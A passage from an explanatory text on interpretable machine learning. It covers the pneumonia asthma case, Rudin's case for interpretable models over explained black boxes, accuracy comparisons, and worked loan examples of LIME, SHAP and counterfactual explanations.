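The researchers decided against using the neural networks on patients. They assumed that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too, and they knew ways to fix it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients. But they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody had found. Pregnant women, for example, might also have survived more often because they received more aggressive care. The project chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same pattern, but the researchers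 could see the weight on asthma and change it.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. They used a model that adds up a separate risk curve for each feature, plus terms for a few pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest. The model showed the asthma pattern again, and it also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to a lower risk of death, two patterns the original project had missed. The team suspected that early and aggressive treatment was again the reason. They also noticed an odd curve for heart rate and found that the data contained no values between 40 and 120. Apparently someone had recorded all of these as zero, meaning normal.

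The case is good evidence that a readable model can help developers find faults that test scores miss, but weaker evidence that reading the model is enough. People noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what doctors already knew, whereas Caruana and colleagues could only guess why predicted risk jumped at about ages 67 and 86. Reading the model also didn't reveal the correct risk for asthmatic patients. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which presents a tool for editing such models, repairs the rule by setting asthma to average risk, but notes that the true risk may be higher.

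Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on what the model is used for. Caruana notes that the unedited model would suit a health insurer. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they usually get, and for that purpose the low predicted risk for asthmatic patients is correct.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

The asthma rule can lead to three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

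- Entering "asthma" lowers the model's output. As with the late payment on the loan form, anyone with access to the model can check this by changing the entry.
- Asthmatic patients in the records died less often than others. This is a fact about the data, and a count can confirm it.
- Asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia. This is a causal claim, and it is false.

A faithful explanation of the model supports only the first claim. If the model fits the data well, the explanation is also some evidence for the second. The third requires an experiment or explicit assumptions about what causes what, including how doctors chose treatments. Readers often skip these steps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that published papers have treated a feature's contribution to a prediction as its importance in the real world, which no standard attribution method justifies without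 strong extra assumptions.

A model can be readable and accurate, behave as expected, and still lead to harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital predicts survival from how fast a tumor grows and treats only the patients likely to live longest, who have slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help most. They die sooner, as the model predicted, and the model's AUC stays the same or improves after deployment.

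Reading this model would not expose the problem. It has one feature, and any cancer doctor would agree that fast-growing tumors shorten life. The model leaves out how treatment changes survival in each group. The asthma rule was easier to catch because it looked wrong.

Scientists can still learn from a black-box model if they choose a question they can answer from its predictions. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) use data on Portuguese students to study how grades in mathematics vary with grades in Portuguese. A neural network with all the available features predicted mathematics grades with a mean squared error of 8.9, against 16.0 for a linear model that used only the Portuguese grade. Researchers cannot read the answer directly from the network's weights, but they can average its predictions over students with the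 same Portuguese grade to estimate those students' expected mathematics grade, with a margin of error. The estimate is fairly precise for Portuguese grades from 8 to 17 on the 20-point scale, and unreliable outside that range, where there were few students. It describes an association, so it does not show that better Portuguese lessons would improve mathematics grades.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish this kind of inference from auditing. An auditor is suspicious of the model, compares it with a known standard, and may care how it handles combinations of features that never occur in reality. A scientist has to trust the model enough to learn from it, which is reasonable only after someone has audited it.

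### Trust as a goal

Trust is the vaguest of Lipton's five goals. If it means confidence that a model is accurate, he argues, test results should provide it and interpretability adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease with a model one understands, the feeling may serve no further purpose. A more useful meaning is willingness to hand over control, which depends on both how many cases the model gets wrong and which ones. People lose nothing by relying on a model that errs only where they also err, but they need to supervise one that fails on cases they find easy.

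Organizations that sell or use models have their own reason to want people to trust those models. Martens and colleagues list five purposes of explanation, the first of which is to make people more likely to accept and adopt a system. A developer who measures success by how much users trust the model will count a persuasive but false explanation as a good one. Martens and colleagues warn that a convincing explanation can lead a doctor to follow bad advice, because it fits what the doctor already believes even though the model works differently. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) warn in *Explainable AI* that post hoc justifications can create a false sense of understanding, and they want researchers to test explanations for faithfulness and stability.

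People can also trust a model too little. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a black-box model that analyzed emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. It detected more cases than the dispatchers did, and faster, but in a randomized trial its alerts did not significantly increase the number of cardiac arrests that dispatchers recognized. Hildt suggests that dispatchers may have hesitated because the alerts came without explanations. The many false alarms are another possible reason, and no study has established the cause. Explanations that made every alert more convincing would also have sent more ambulances to false alarms. To rely on the model appropriately, dispatchers needed help telling correct alerts from false ones. The readable asthma rule also supported appropriate reliance,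 in that case by giving the researchers reason to trust their models less.

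## Interpretability as a constraint on the model

The pneumonia researchers could correct the weight on asthma because they had chosen a kind of model that let them see it. A developer who wants that ability has to plan for it before training, by limiting which models the learning algorithm may return. *Interpretable Machine Learning* expresses this as an optimization problem:

minimize (1/*n*) Σ Loss(*f*, *z*ᵢ) + *C* × Penalty(*f*) over all *f* in *F*, subject to Constraint(*f*)

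The algorithm searches a class of models *F*, such as all decision trees, for one with a low average error on the *n* past cases *z*ᵢ. A constraint excludes some models outright, while a penalty leaves them available but adds *C* times their complexity to their error.

For trees and rule lists, Rudin minimizes the share of misclassified training cases plus λ times the size of the model. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a part to the model only if doing so cuts the training error by at least 1 percentage point.

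Suppose the four kinds of applicant in the loan table are equally common, and the size of a tree is its number of endings. A tree with one ending predicts that everyone repays, and it is wrong for 30 percent of past borrowers. The tree that splits on debt and then on late payments has three endings and is wrong for 25 percent. With λ at 0.01, the totals are 0.31 and 0.28, so the algorithm returns the tree with three endings. With λ at 0.03, they are 0.33 and 0.34, so it returns the tree with one ending.

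The example also shows why the search can be hard. Neither question reduces the error by itself, because most borrowers in every group it creates still repay. An algorithm that added one question at a time, and kept only those that immediately reduced this error, would never find the better tree. CART, the 1984 program behind many decision trees, uses a different measure to choose questions, but it also works from the top down and never goes back to fix a bad early choice. On a small standard problem called Monk 2, CART produced a tree with 16 endings that got 69.4 percent of test cases right. GOSDT, a newer algorithm that searches for the best balance of error and size, produced one with nine endings that got 73.2 percent right. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the B Breiman gave decision trees for prediction was a grade for CART rather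 than for decision trees in general.

### Sparsity, additivity and monotonicity

A sparse model has few features, rules or decision-tree leaves, so a person can check its whole calculation. An additive model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so a reader can study one feature without thinking about the others. In a monotonic model, the prediction either never falls or never rises as a chosen feature increases. For example, an extra late payment never lowers the predicted risk.

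Scorecards, which assign small whole-number points, are both sparse and additive. Rudin gives an example produced by RiskSLIM, an algorithm that chooses points between −10 and 10, with a penalty for each feature used. The scorecard has five lines and predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. Two or more prior arrests add a point, being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A total of 1 means a risk of 50.0 percent, 2 means 73.1 percent and 3 means 88.1 percent, so each point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. Developers sometimes make scorecards by rounding the weights of a logistic regression, but Rudin reports that this tends to reduce accuracy.

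A generalized additive model replaces points with curves:

score(*x*) = *b* + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ)

Each *f* depends on one feature, so anyone can plot it as a curve. In a linear model, every curve is a straight line. Rudin gives age as a reason to let the curves bend, since the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. Developers can also add terms for pairs of features, as Caruana and colleagues did in their pneumonia model. In the loan example, adding 0.20 for having both high debt and a late payment would raise the linear model's estimate from 0.40 to the correct 0.60.

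The curves can come from a method that is itself hard to interpret. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, train a small neural network for each feature and each selected pair of features. They add penalties or restrictions for sparsity, monotonicity and smoothness, the last of which keeps a price from jumping when a feature changes slightly. A plot shows exactly what each network contributes to the price, so nobody needs to understand the networks' weights.

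### The three-rule list and COMPAS

A rule list works from the top, and the first rule that fits a person decides the prediction. Rudin compares the secret COMPAS score with a list that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict arrest.
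3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The first line ignores criminal history, so it predicts arrest for a 20-year-old man with no prior offenses. On his 21st birthday, the prediction changes to no arrest. A court might also object that the line depends on sex.

The second line applies to both sexes and has an odd effect on young women. A 20-year-old woman with two prior offenses matches none of the first three lines, so the list predicts no arrest. When she turns 21, the second line applies and the prediction becomes arrest, although she has committed no new offense.

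The third line applies at every age, regardless of when the offenses happened. A 60-year-old whose four offenses date from their twenties gets the same prediction as a 25-year-old with four recent ones. The last line applies to everyone else, including a 30-year-old with three prior offenses.

Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS have similar rates of false positives and false negatives on the Broward County data. CORELS took less than a minute to prove that no other rule list had a lower total of error and size. Courts pay for a license to use COMPAS, but this evidence suggests that neither its many extra factors nor its secrecy made it noticeably more accurate in that county. The comparison does not show that either tool is accurate enough to justify jailing anyone. The list also gives only a yes-or-no prediction, and a judge may want a probability.

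The list's oddities are also easier to find. Neither the list nor COMPAS includes the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to weigh separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS leaves it out, but anyone who reads the list's four lines can see that it is missing there.

### Rudin's argument against explained black boxes

Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation can't be completely faithful to a black box, because an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would equal it, and people could use the explanation instead. Rudin adds that an interpretable model with the same accuracy often exists, and concludes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when such a model exists.

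The premise about faithfulness is correct for explanations meant to reproduce a model's output on every input, but many explanations have a narrower purpose. For example, "Without the late payment, you would have got the loan" is exactly true of the refused applicant but incomplete, because it covers only one person and one change.

Rudin replies that incomplete explanations, such as saliency maps, can leave out important information. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that affected a network's output. For a photograph of a dog, the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Both maps may have correctly shown which parts of the image the network used, but neither showed why it assigned one label rather than the other.

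Rudin argues that if an explanation approximates the whole model and agrees with it 90 percent of the time, people can't trust it, because a tenth of the explanations are wrong. How much this matters depends on which cases it gets wrong. Suppose a lender refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants, and the explanation disagrees with the model on 100 cases. If all 100 are among the refused, half of the people who most need an explanation get a false one. An auditor who wants to know the model's general tendencies might still find the approximation useful.

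An explanation can match all of a model's outputs without using the same features. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may use race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. ProPublica's model could therefore summarize fairly well who gets high scores and still be wrong about how COMPAS calculates them.

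Partial faithfulness can therefore be enough for a narrow question if someone can check the answer on the model itself, as the lender can for the late payment. A defendant can't check a secret score this way, so she can't know whether her case is in the accurate 90 percent.

### Why a simple accurate model may exist

The premise about accuracy rests partly on a theory about how many good models a dataset allows. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set, which takes its name from a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same crime:

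*R*(*F*, θ) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + θ }

Here *L* is the average error on the training data, *f*\* is the best model in the class *F*, and θ is the margin within which a model counts as "almost as good". The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in *F* that belong to this set. The set depends heavily on θ. In the loan example, a margin of 0.05 is large enough to include the tree that predicts repayment for everyone.

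Semenova and colleagues begin with an artificial case in which 1 percent of a very large class of models are good and 500 models, picked at random, serve as the "simple" ones. The chance that none of the 500 is good is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 percent. A simple class scattered widely among the complex models will almost certainly contain a good one if enough models are good.

Real scorecards and short trees are not a random sample, so the main theorem has two other conditions. Every model in the Rashomon set of the complex class must have a simple model close to it, and models that are close together must have similar errors. Under these conditions, if the Rashomon set is big enough to hold many separate neighborhoods of good models, each one contains at least one simple model.

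When either condition fails, a large Rashomon set doesn't guarantee that a simple, accurate model exists. The simple models might all be clustered in one part of the class, far from the accurate ones, or the set might consist of thousands of variations on one complicated model. Semenova and colleagues admit that most of the conditions are hard to verify in practice, so they suggest checking indirectly, by seeing whether very different algorithms reach similar accuracy on a dataset. If they do, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed.

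Rudin also explains why large Rashomon sets should be common in lending, medicine and criminal justice. Outcomes in these fields are noisy, meaning two people with identical records can have different outcomes. Noise makes it easier for a flexible model to fit accidents in the training data, so analysts who test on held-out cases end up choosing a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models are about equally good. Simple models often tie with complex ones because there is little more for any model to learn from the available features, and models that tie may still predict poorly.

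### Evidence on the cost in accuracy

A constraint can never reduce the lowest achievable error on training data, because the algorithm chooses from a smaller set of models. Only tests can show whether it increases the error on new cases.

The closest real match to the loan example is a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, with 23 features of credit history. FICO released it for a 2018 competition in which entrants were to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, compared several methods on it:

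| Model | Test accuracy (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7 ± 1.7 | 0.757 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2 ± 2.2 | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3 ± 2.4 | 0.789 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1 ± 2.3 | 0.801 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8 ± 2.0 | 0.806 |
| Sparse additive model, 11 features | 72.4 ± 1.2 | 0.791 |
| Single tree with seven endings | about 72 | not given |

Boosted trees are an ensemble in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The differences are mostly smaller than the variation between test splits, so the table does not show that the additive model is better than the neural network. It also shows no sign that requiring the model to be additive worsens performance. Bruce Hoadley had reported a similar result in his comment on Breiman's paper, where a large scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights, but Breiman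 thought credit scoring was an exception.

Tests on many datasets suggest that requiring a model to be readable need not make it less accurate, although readable models do not always perform best. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested an additive model with pair terms on the 300 datasets of the TALENT benchmark. The model ranked in the top third of about 30 methods, close to the leading boosted trees and neural networks. For 40 datasets, the researchers then removed a connected region of cases from the training data, so that the test cases were unlike anything in training. The additive model's performance fell less than that of LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree program (*p* = 0.006). This would help a lender that meets a new kind of applicant, but the paper did not test what happens when the relationship between features and outcomes changes.

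The model behind this result has a surface for every pair of features, and 23 features make 253 pairs. Its high rank is therefore weak evidence that a model someone could read would do as well. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the surfaces in such models are often too irregular for practitioners to interpret or compare with what they know, and restricts each one to a simple hill shape. On six datasets, the restricted models matched ordinary additive models and came close to the accuracy of models with unrestricted pairs, a small loss that is worth accepting for readability.

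Other recent results are also mixed. *XNNTab* (2025) introduces a neural network designed to be interpretable, which beat standard interpretable models such as logistic regression and single trees on nearly all its datasets, so those older models must have been giving up some accuracy. The network matched boosted trees on two datasets and fell slightly behind them on another. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that, for predicting quantities, the best were boosted additive models and formulas found by automated search. Accuracy can therefore depend as much on which interpretable model is chosen as on the decision to use one.

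In two applied studies, constraints also seem to reduce performance little, if at all. Laub and colleagues found that their insurance model predicted better than the alternatives in most comparisons. In *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) used short trees to assign unemployed people in Switzerland to job programs, and estimated that requiring interpretability and fairness would reduce average employment only slightly.

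Most of these comparisons come from researchers who were proposing their own models. Rudin warns that machine learning journals and conferences reward new methods that outperform existing ones, which encourages researchers to tune the competing methods badly. That warning applies equally to papers in favor of interpretable models.

Rudin also makes the stronger claim that interpretability often improves accuracy. The evidence is a project to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using records going back to the 19th century. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. A readable model let power engineers spot errors in the data, and fixing them improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. The claim is plausible for messy records, but no second team tried to clean the same data with the help of a black box.

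Part of the dispute comes from different ideas of what counts as interpretable. *Interpretable Machine Learning* accepts that accuracy almost always suffers when a model becomes extremely small, and denies only that accuracy and interpretability conflict in general. By that standard, an additive model with 11 curves is interpretable. A defendant who needs a score she can work out in her head may have to accept a less accurate one.

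### Images and text

The results for tables do not carry over to images and text. Each column of a loan table means something by itself, but a single pixel does not, so a model limited to a few pixels would be neither accurate nor readable. Rudin adds that the labels are less noisy. Whether a photograph contains a chair is fixed by the photograph, so a flexible model has much more to learn, and large neural networks clearly perform best.

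Rudin proposes building a different constraint into the network. One such network, which identifies birds, finds parts of training photographs that are typical of a species, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. It compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes and adds up the similarities to choose a species. These comparisons are the model's actual calculation. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. However, the network also learns what counts as similar, so a reader can see that it matched two heads but not whether it matched them by color, shape or lighting.

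Some medical predictions fall between these cases. When a hospital uses a scan to predict whether a patient will develop cancer, the input is raw pixels, but the outcome is uncertain. Given the theory about noise, simple models might do well on this task, but they might also do poorly because the input lacks meaningful features.

### When accuracy is equal, and when it isn't

If an interpretable model is as accurate as the black box, Rudin's argument for using it is strong, because the black box predicts no better and its faults are harder to find. Rudin suggests a law against using black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

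Such a law would have to define "equally accurate". In the FICO comparison, results varied by about 2 percentage points between test splits. For a lender with 100,000 applicants, a difference of 1 point means 1,000 more wrong decisions. A regulator would need a large test set to detect that difference, and would have to decide whether being able to read the model was worth the extra errors. Rudin's argument doesn't settle that question because it covers only models that are equally accurate. Rudin reports never having found a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but this is one researcher's experience, mostly with tabular data.

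Rudin's weaker proposal would require organizations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. This would at least show how much accuracy would be lost by using an interpretable model instead. A seller of a black box would have little reason to tune the interpretable model well, though Rudin hopes the risk of public criticism would provide one.

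In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) gives different reasons for favoring interpretable models in medicine. He thinks opacity is a problem when it makes it harder to tell whether a model will work on new patients or harder for doctors to work with the model. He therefore finds interpretable design more promising than post hoc explanation or evidence of reliability alone.

### Objections to simple models

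Sparse models can mislead people because they are easy to read. A rule such as "risk rises above age 50" looks like a medical finding, but the threshold may come from how someone recorded the data. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a method for learning such rules, warns against treating them as causal or diagnostic thresholds unless domain experts have validated them. Rudin and colleagues respond to this concern by arguing that understandable models have understandable flaws. *Interpretable Machine Learning* adds that the aim is to let people decide whether to trust a model, and distrust may be the right decision. This response works if someone with the right knowledge reads the model. But the cancer model that withheld radiotherapy had only one feature, and its flaw was not visible in the model.

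The features may also be unintelligible. ExternalRiskEstimate, one of the FICO features, appears to be a risk score from another source. A tree that first splits on this score may have only seven leaves, but the applicant still can't see how the score was calculated. Rudin and colleagues found that scrambling this feature increased the error of boosted trees by 18 percent and that of the two-layer additive model by only 1 percent. Their results suggest that a developer with many equally good models can reduce this problem by choosing one that barely uses the opaque feature. This freedom to choose also has a disadvantage for applicants, who may get different decisions from equally accurate models.

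Simplicity is also different from comprehension. *Interpretable Machine Learning* acknowledges that people can reject an explanation of something complex because it seems too simple. For loans, it suggests feeding the results of several small models, such as one for length of credit and one for history of default, into a larger model. Experiments are needed to test whether loan officers can use such a model correctly.

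Finally, constraints take computing time and expertise. Finding the best sparse tree can get exponentially harder as the number of features grows. In 2021, the best methods took up to about ten minutes for thousands of cases and a few dozen yes/no features. GOSDT found the seven-ending tree for the FICO data in 8.1 seconds, so the computing time is often tolerable. Expertise is scarcer, and it is needed to construct meaningful features and decide which constraints suit the subject. Rudin argues that this work costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision. That may well be true for society, but the company that pays for the work does not bear the harm. A company that charges for each prediction could also lose its income if the model were simple enough for anyone to copy onto an index card. Rudin therefore suggests paying developers a lump sum for models that they release to the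 public.

### Deriving the constraints

So far the constraints have come from experience: sparsity helps with tables, prototypes help with birds. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, try to derive them from a description of the person who has to understand the model. Their "bounded formal user" has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way to decide how far each concept applies, and limited time to reason. They propose three premises about what makes a model interpretable to such a user:

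- The model and the user mean the same thing by each concept. If a lender's model has a concept called "late payment", changes that make it apply more strongly for the user must also make it apply more strongly in the model.
- The output depends only on these concepts. If they stay the same, changing anything else about the application must leave the decision unchanged.
- The model combines concepts only in ways the user can follow. A rule with a thousand conditions fails, even if each condition is clear.

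Barbiero and colleagues turn each premise into a symmetry, which is a change to the input that must leave some property of the model the same. For example, changing the background of a photograph must not affect whether the model classifies an object as an apple. They use the symmetries to derive constraints that measure how far a model departs from the ideal. Developers can add these measures to the training error as penalties, which encourages interpretability without guaranteeing it. They can also build the constraints into the model's structure, which makes the constraints hold for every input, including inputs unlike the training data.

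The premises explain several of the objections above. A tree that depends on ExternalRiskEstimate breaks the first premise if the applicant does not know what the feature means, and an additive model with 253 surfaces probably breaks the third. The first premise covers what "late payment" means but not how it affects the output, so a developer would have to separately add the lender's rule that late payments never lower the predicted risk.

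Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and interpretability comes from how people design models. They report that language models built on their principles performed as well as comparable opaque ones, which extends the case for interpretable design to text, where short rules and scorecards are of little use. The result depends on their definition of the user, and they say that different premises would produce a different theory. A model that satisfies all three premises is interpretable to a bounded formal user, but a refused applicant may have a smaller vocabulary and less time than that user.

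## Explanations computed after training

A lender that uses a black-box model can still explain a refusal to the applicant by running a separate procedure on the trained model. Well-known procedures include LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search. They return different results for the same model and applicant because they are designed to answer different questions.

### LIME's local surrogate

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) imitates the black box around one case with a linear model that people can read. Researchers call the imitation a surrogate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method, which has five steps:

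1. Describe the case as a list of parts that are present or absent, such as the words in a message or the patches of a photograph.
2. Make thousands of copies of the case, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. Run the black box on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the original case and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.
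5. Fit a linear model with at most *K* parts to the outputs, counting errors on heavily weighted copies the most.

The result is a list of up to *K* numbers, each showing how much one part raises or lowers the output near this case.

The loan applicant has two parts to remove, high debt and the late payment, so there are four possible copies, whose outputs are the four lines of the loan table. If all four count equally, the surrogate's coefficients are 0.30 for debt and 0.20 for the late payment. Because the surrogate is linear, it predicts 0.55 for the applicant herself instead of the model's 0.60.

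If each removal cuts a copy's weight to a tenth, the two numbers become 0.38 and 0.28, and the surrogate's prediction for the applicant is almost exactly 0.60. But for someone with neither feature, the surrogate predicts −0.07, which is impossible for a probability. Ribeiro and colleagues aim for accuracy only near the case, and the analyst has to choose what counts as near.

LIME can still reveal faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a classifier that labeled newsgroup posts as Christianity or atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

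### Shapley values and the choice of comparison

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output for some comparison population. The share of feature *i* is

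φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where *M* is the number of features and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in the comparison population. In other words, SHAP reveals the applicant's features one at a time, records how much each one moves the average, and averages these movements over all possible orders.

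With two features there are only two orders, so each counts for half. The lender could compare the applicant with a person who has neither feature. Or it could use a population in which 90 percent have high debt and 10 percent have a late payment, independently of each other. The average outputs are:

| Features revealed | Compared with a person with neither | Compared with the population |
|---|---|---|
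| None | 0.10 | 0.308 |
| High debt | 0.30 | 0.330 |
| Late payment | 0.20 | 0.560 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0.600 |

The 0.308 is the average of the four risks in the loan table, weighted by how common each kind of applicant is (0.09 × 0.10 + 0.81 × 0.30 + 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.09 × 0.60). The 0.330 is the average risk for people with high debt (0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.60). The 0.560 is the average risk for people with a late payment (0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.60).

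Against a person with neither feature, the attributions are:

- Debt: ½ × [(0.30 − 0.10) + (0.60 − 0.20)] = 0.30
- Late payment: ½ × [(0.20 − 0.10) + (0.60 − 0.30)] = 0.20

Against the population, they are:

- Debt: ½ × [(0.330 − 0.308) + (0.600 − 0.560)] = 0.031
- Late payment: ½ × [(0.560 − 0.308) + (0.600 − 0.330)] = 0.261

Both answers are correct. The first pair adds up to 0.50, the gap between the applicant's 0.60 and the 0.10 of a person with neither feature. The second adds up to 0.292, the gap between 0.60 and the population average of 0.308. When nine people in ten have high debt, learning that this applicant has it hardly changes the expected prediction, so debt's attribution is close to zero. If everyone in the population had high debt, it would be exactly zero. Yet her predicted risk would still fall from 0.60 to 0.20 if she cleared the debt.

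Lundberg and Lee proved that only the Shapley formula satisfies three conditions at once. The attributions must add up to the output, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature whose contribution grows must not lose credit. The proof settles how to divide the gap, but someone still has to choose the comparison that defines it. The 23 features in the FICO data can form more than 8 million sets, which makes the full calculation slow, so SHAP programs usually estimate the values by sampling or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

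### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) expresses the search for one as an optimization problem:

min over *x*′, max over λ: λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

*x* is the person's real data, *x*′ is an altered version, *y*′ is the desired output and *d* measures the distance between *x* and *x*′. While training adjusts a model's weights until its outputs fit the data, this search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts *x*′, raising λ until the output is close enough to *y*′.

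The result depends on the distance *d*. In one example, a neural network predicted law students' first-year grades from their college grades, entrance exam scores and race. One student had a college average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, and the search looked for changes that would give her an average predicted grade. With ordinary squared distance, it proposed a college average of 8.4, which no student could have. Rescaling each feature by how much it varies between students changed the proposal to a college average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. The researchers recommend a distance that divides each change by the feature's typical variation and adds up the results, because this tends to alter only a few features.

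The lender can do the search by hand for the refused applicant. Removing the late payment lowers her predicted risk to 0.30, and removing the high debt lowers it to 0.20. Both are below the threshold of 0.35, so either change alone reverses the refusal. She has two equally short counterfactuals, and a search that starts from a random point could return either one. If the lender reports only the late payment, its explanation is true but omits an equally good alternative. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* suggests giving people several counterfactuals, since a single one may depend on something they cannot change.

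### Explanations as statistics of functions

In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue that all these procedures summarize something complicated in a few numbers, as statisticians do. An explanation summarizes a function, the model, much as a mean summarizes a probability distribution. They define a statistic of a function as a rule that takes a function, a probability distribution and a data point, and returns a short list of numbers. SHAP, LIME, error rates and measures of fairness all fit this definition. It also explains why the two SHAP answers above differ, since they use the same function and applicant but different distributions.

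A number that summarizes a model may not help answer any question people have. Bordt and colleagues therefore say that a statistic has an interpretation only if it formalizes an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear. They describe two ways to argue for this. One is to show that independent attempts to formalize the concept converge. For example, several definitions of computability turned out to be equivalent, which suggests that they captured the same idea. The other is to list the properties that any formal version of the concept should have and prove that only one candidate has them all.

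Counterfactuals meet this standard because they formalize the question "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" Bordt and colleagues judge that anchors, which are rules such as "applicants with high debt and a late payment are nearly always refused", also meet it, but that most feature attributions do not. Feature attribution methods are supposed to show which features are important, but their results differ so much that they can't all be formalizing the same concept.

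Disagreement among explanation methods shows that at most one of them captures importance, but one of them still might. Lundberg and Lee's theorem even supports SHAP by deriving it from a set of desired properties. But SHAP values depend on a comparison population, which the theorem doesn't supply and which few people have in mind when they ask which feature was important. A SHAP value measures roughly how far a feature moved the model's output from the average for that population, averaged over every order of revealing the features. A lender could state this clearly, but it probably wouldn't answer the applicant's question.

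### How often methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. One described a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

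The researchers then compared six attribution methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted defendants' COMPAS scores from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on a German credit dataset with 20 features. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. But LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90, when both divided the image into the same patches.

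Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, as in the loan example, where three different pairs of numbers were all correct for one applicant. But people may treat the methods as rival answers to the same question and choose between them for poor reasons. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86 percent of responses, participants relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favorite method, or did not know how to choose.

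Newer evidence is similar. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who between them used 16 attribution techniques. About 53 percent had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29 percent because rigorous research supported it. Even so, about three quarters found the explanations moderately or significantly helpful. People who had good experiences may have been more willing to answer, and the survey could not show whether respondents had understood the explanations correctly.

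### The comparison with p-values

Bordt and colleagues compare explanations with p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. Scientists often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. If trained scientists misread p-values, people will surely misread SHAP values, which are more complicated.

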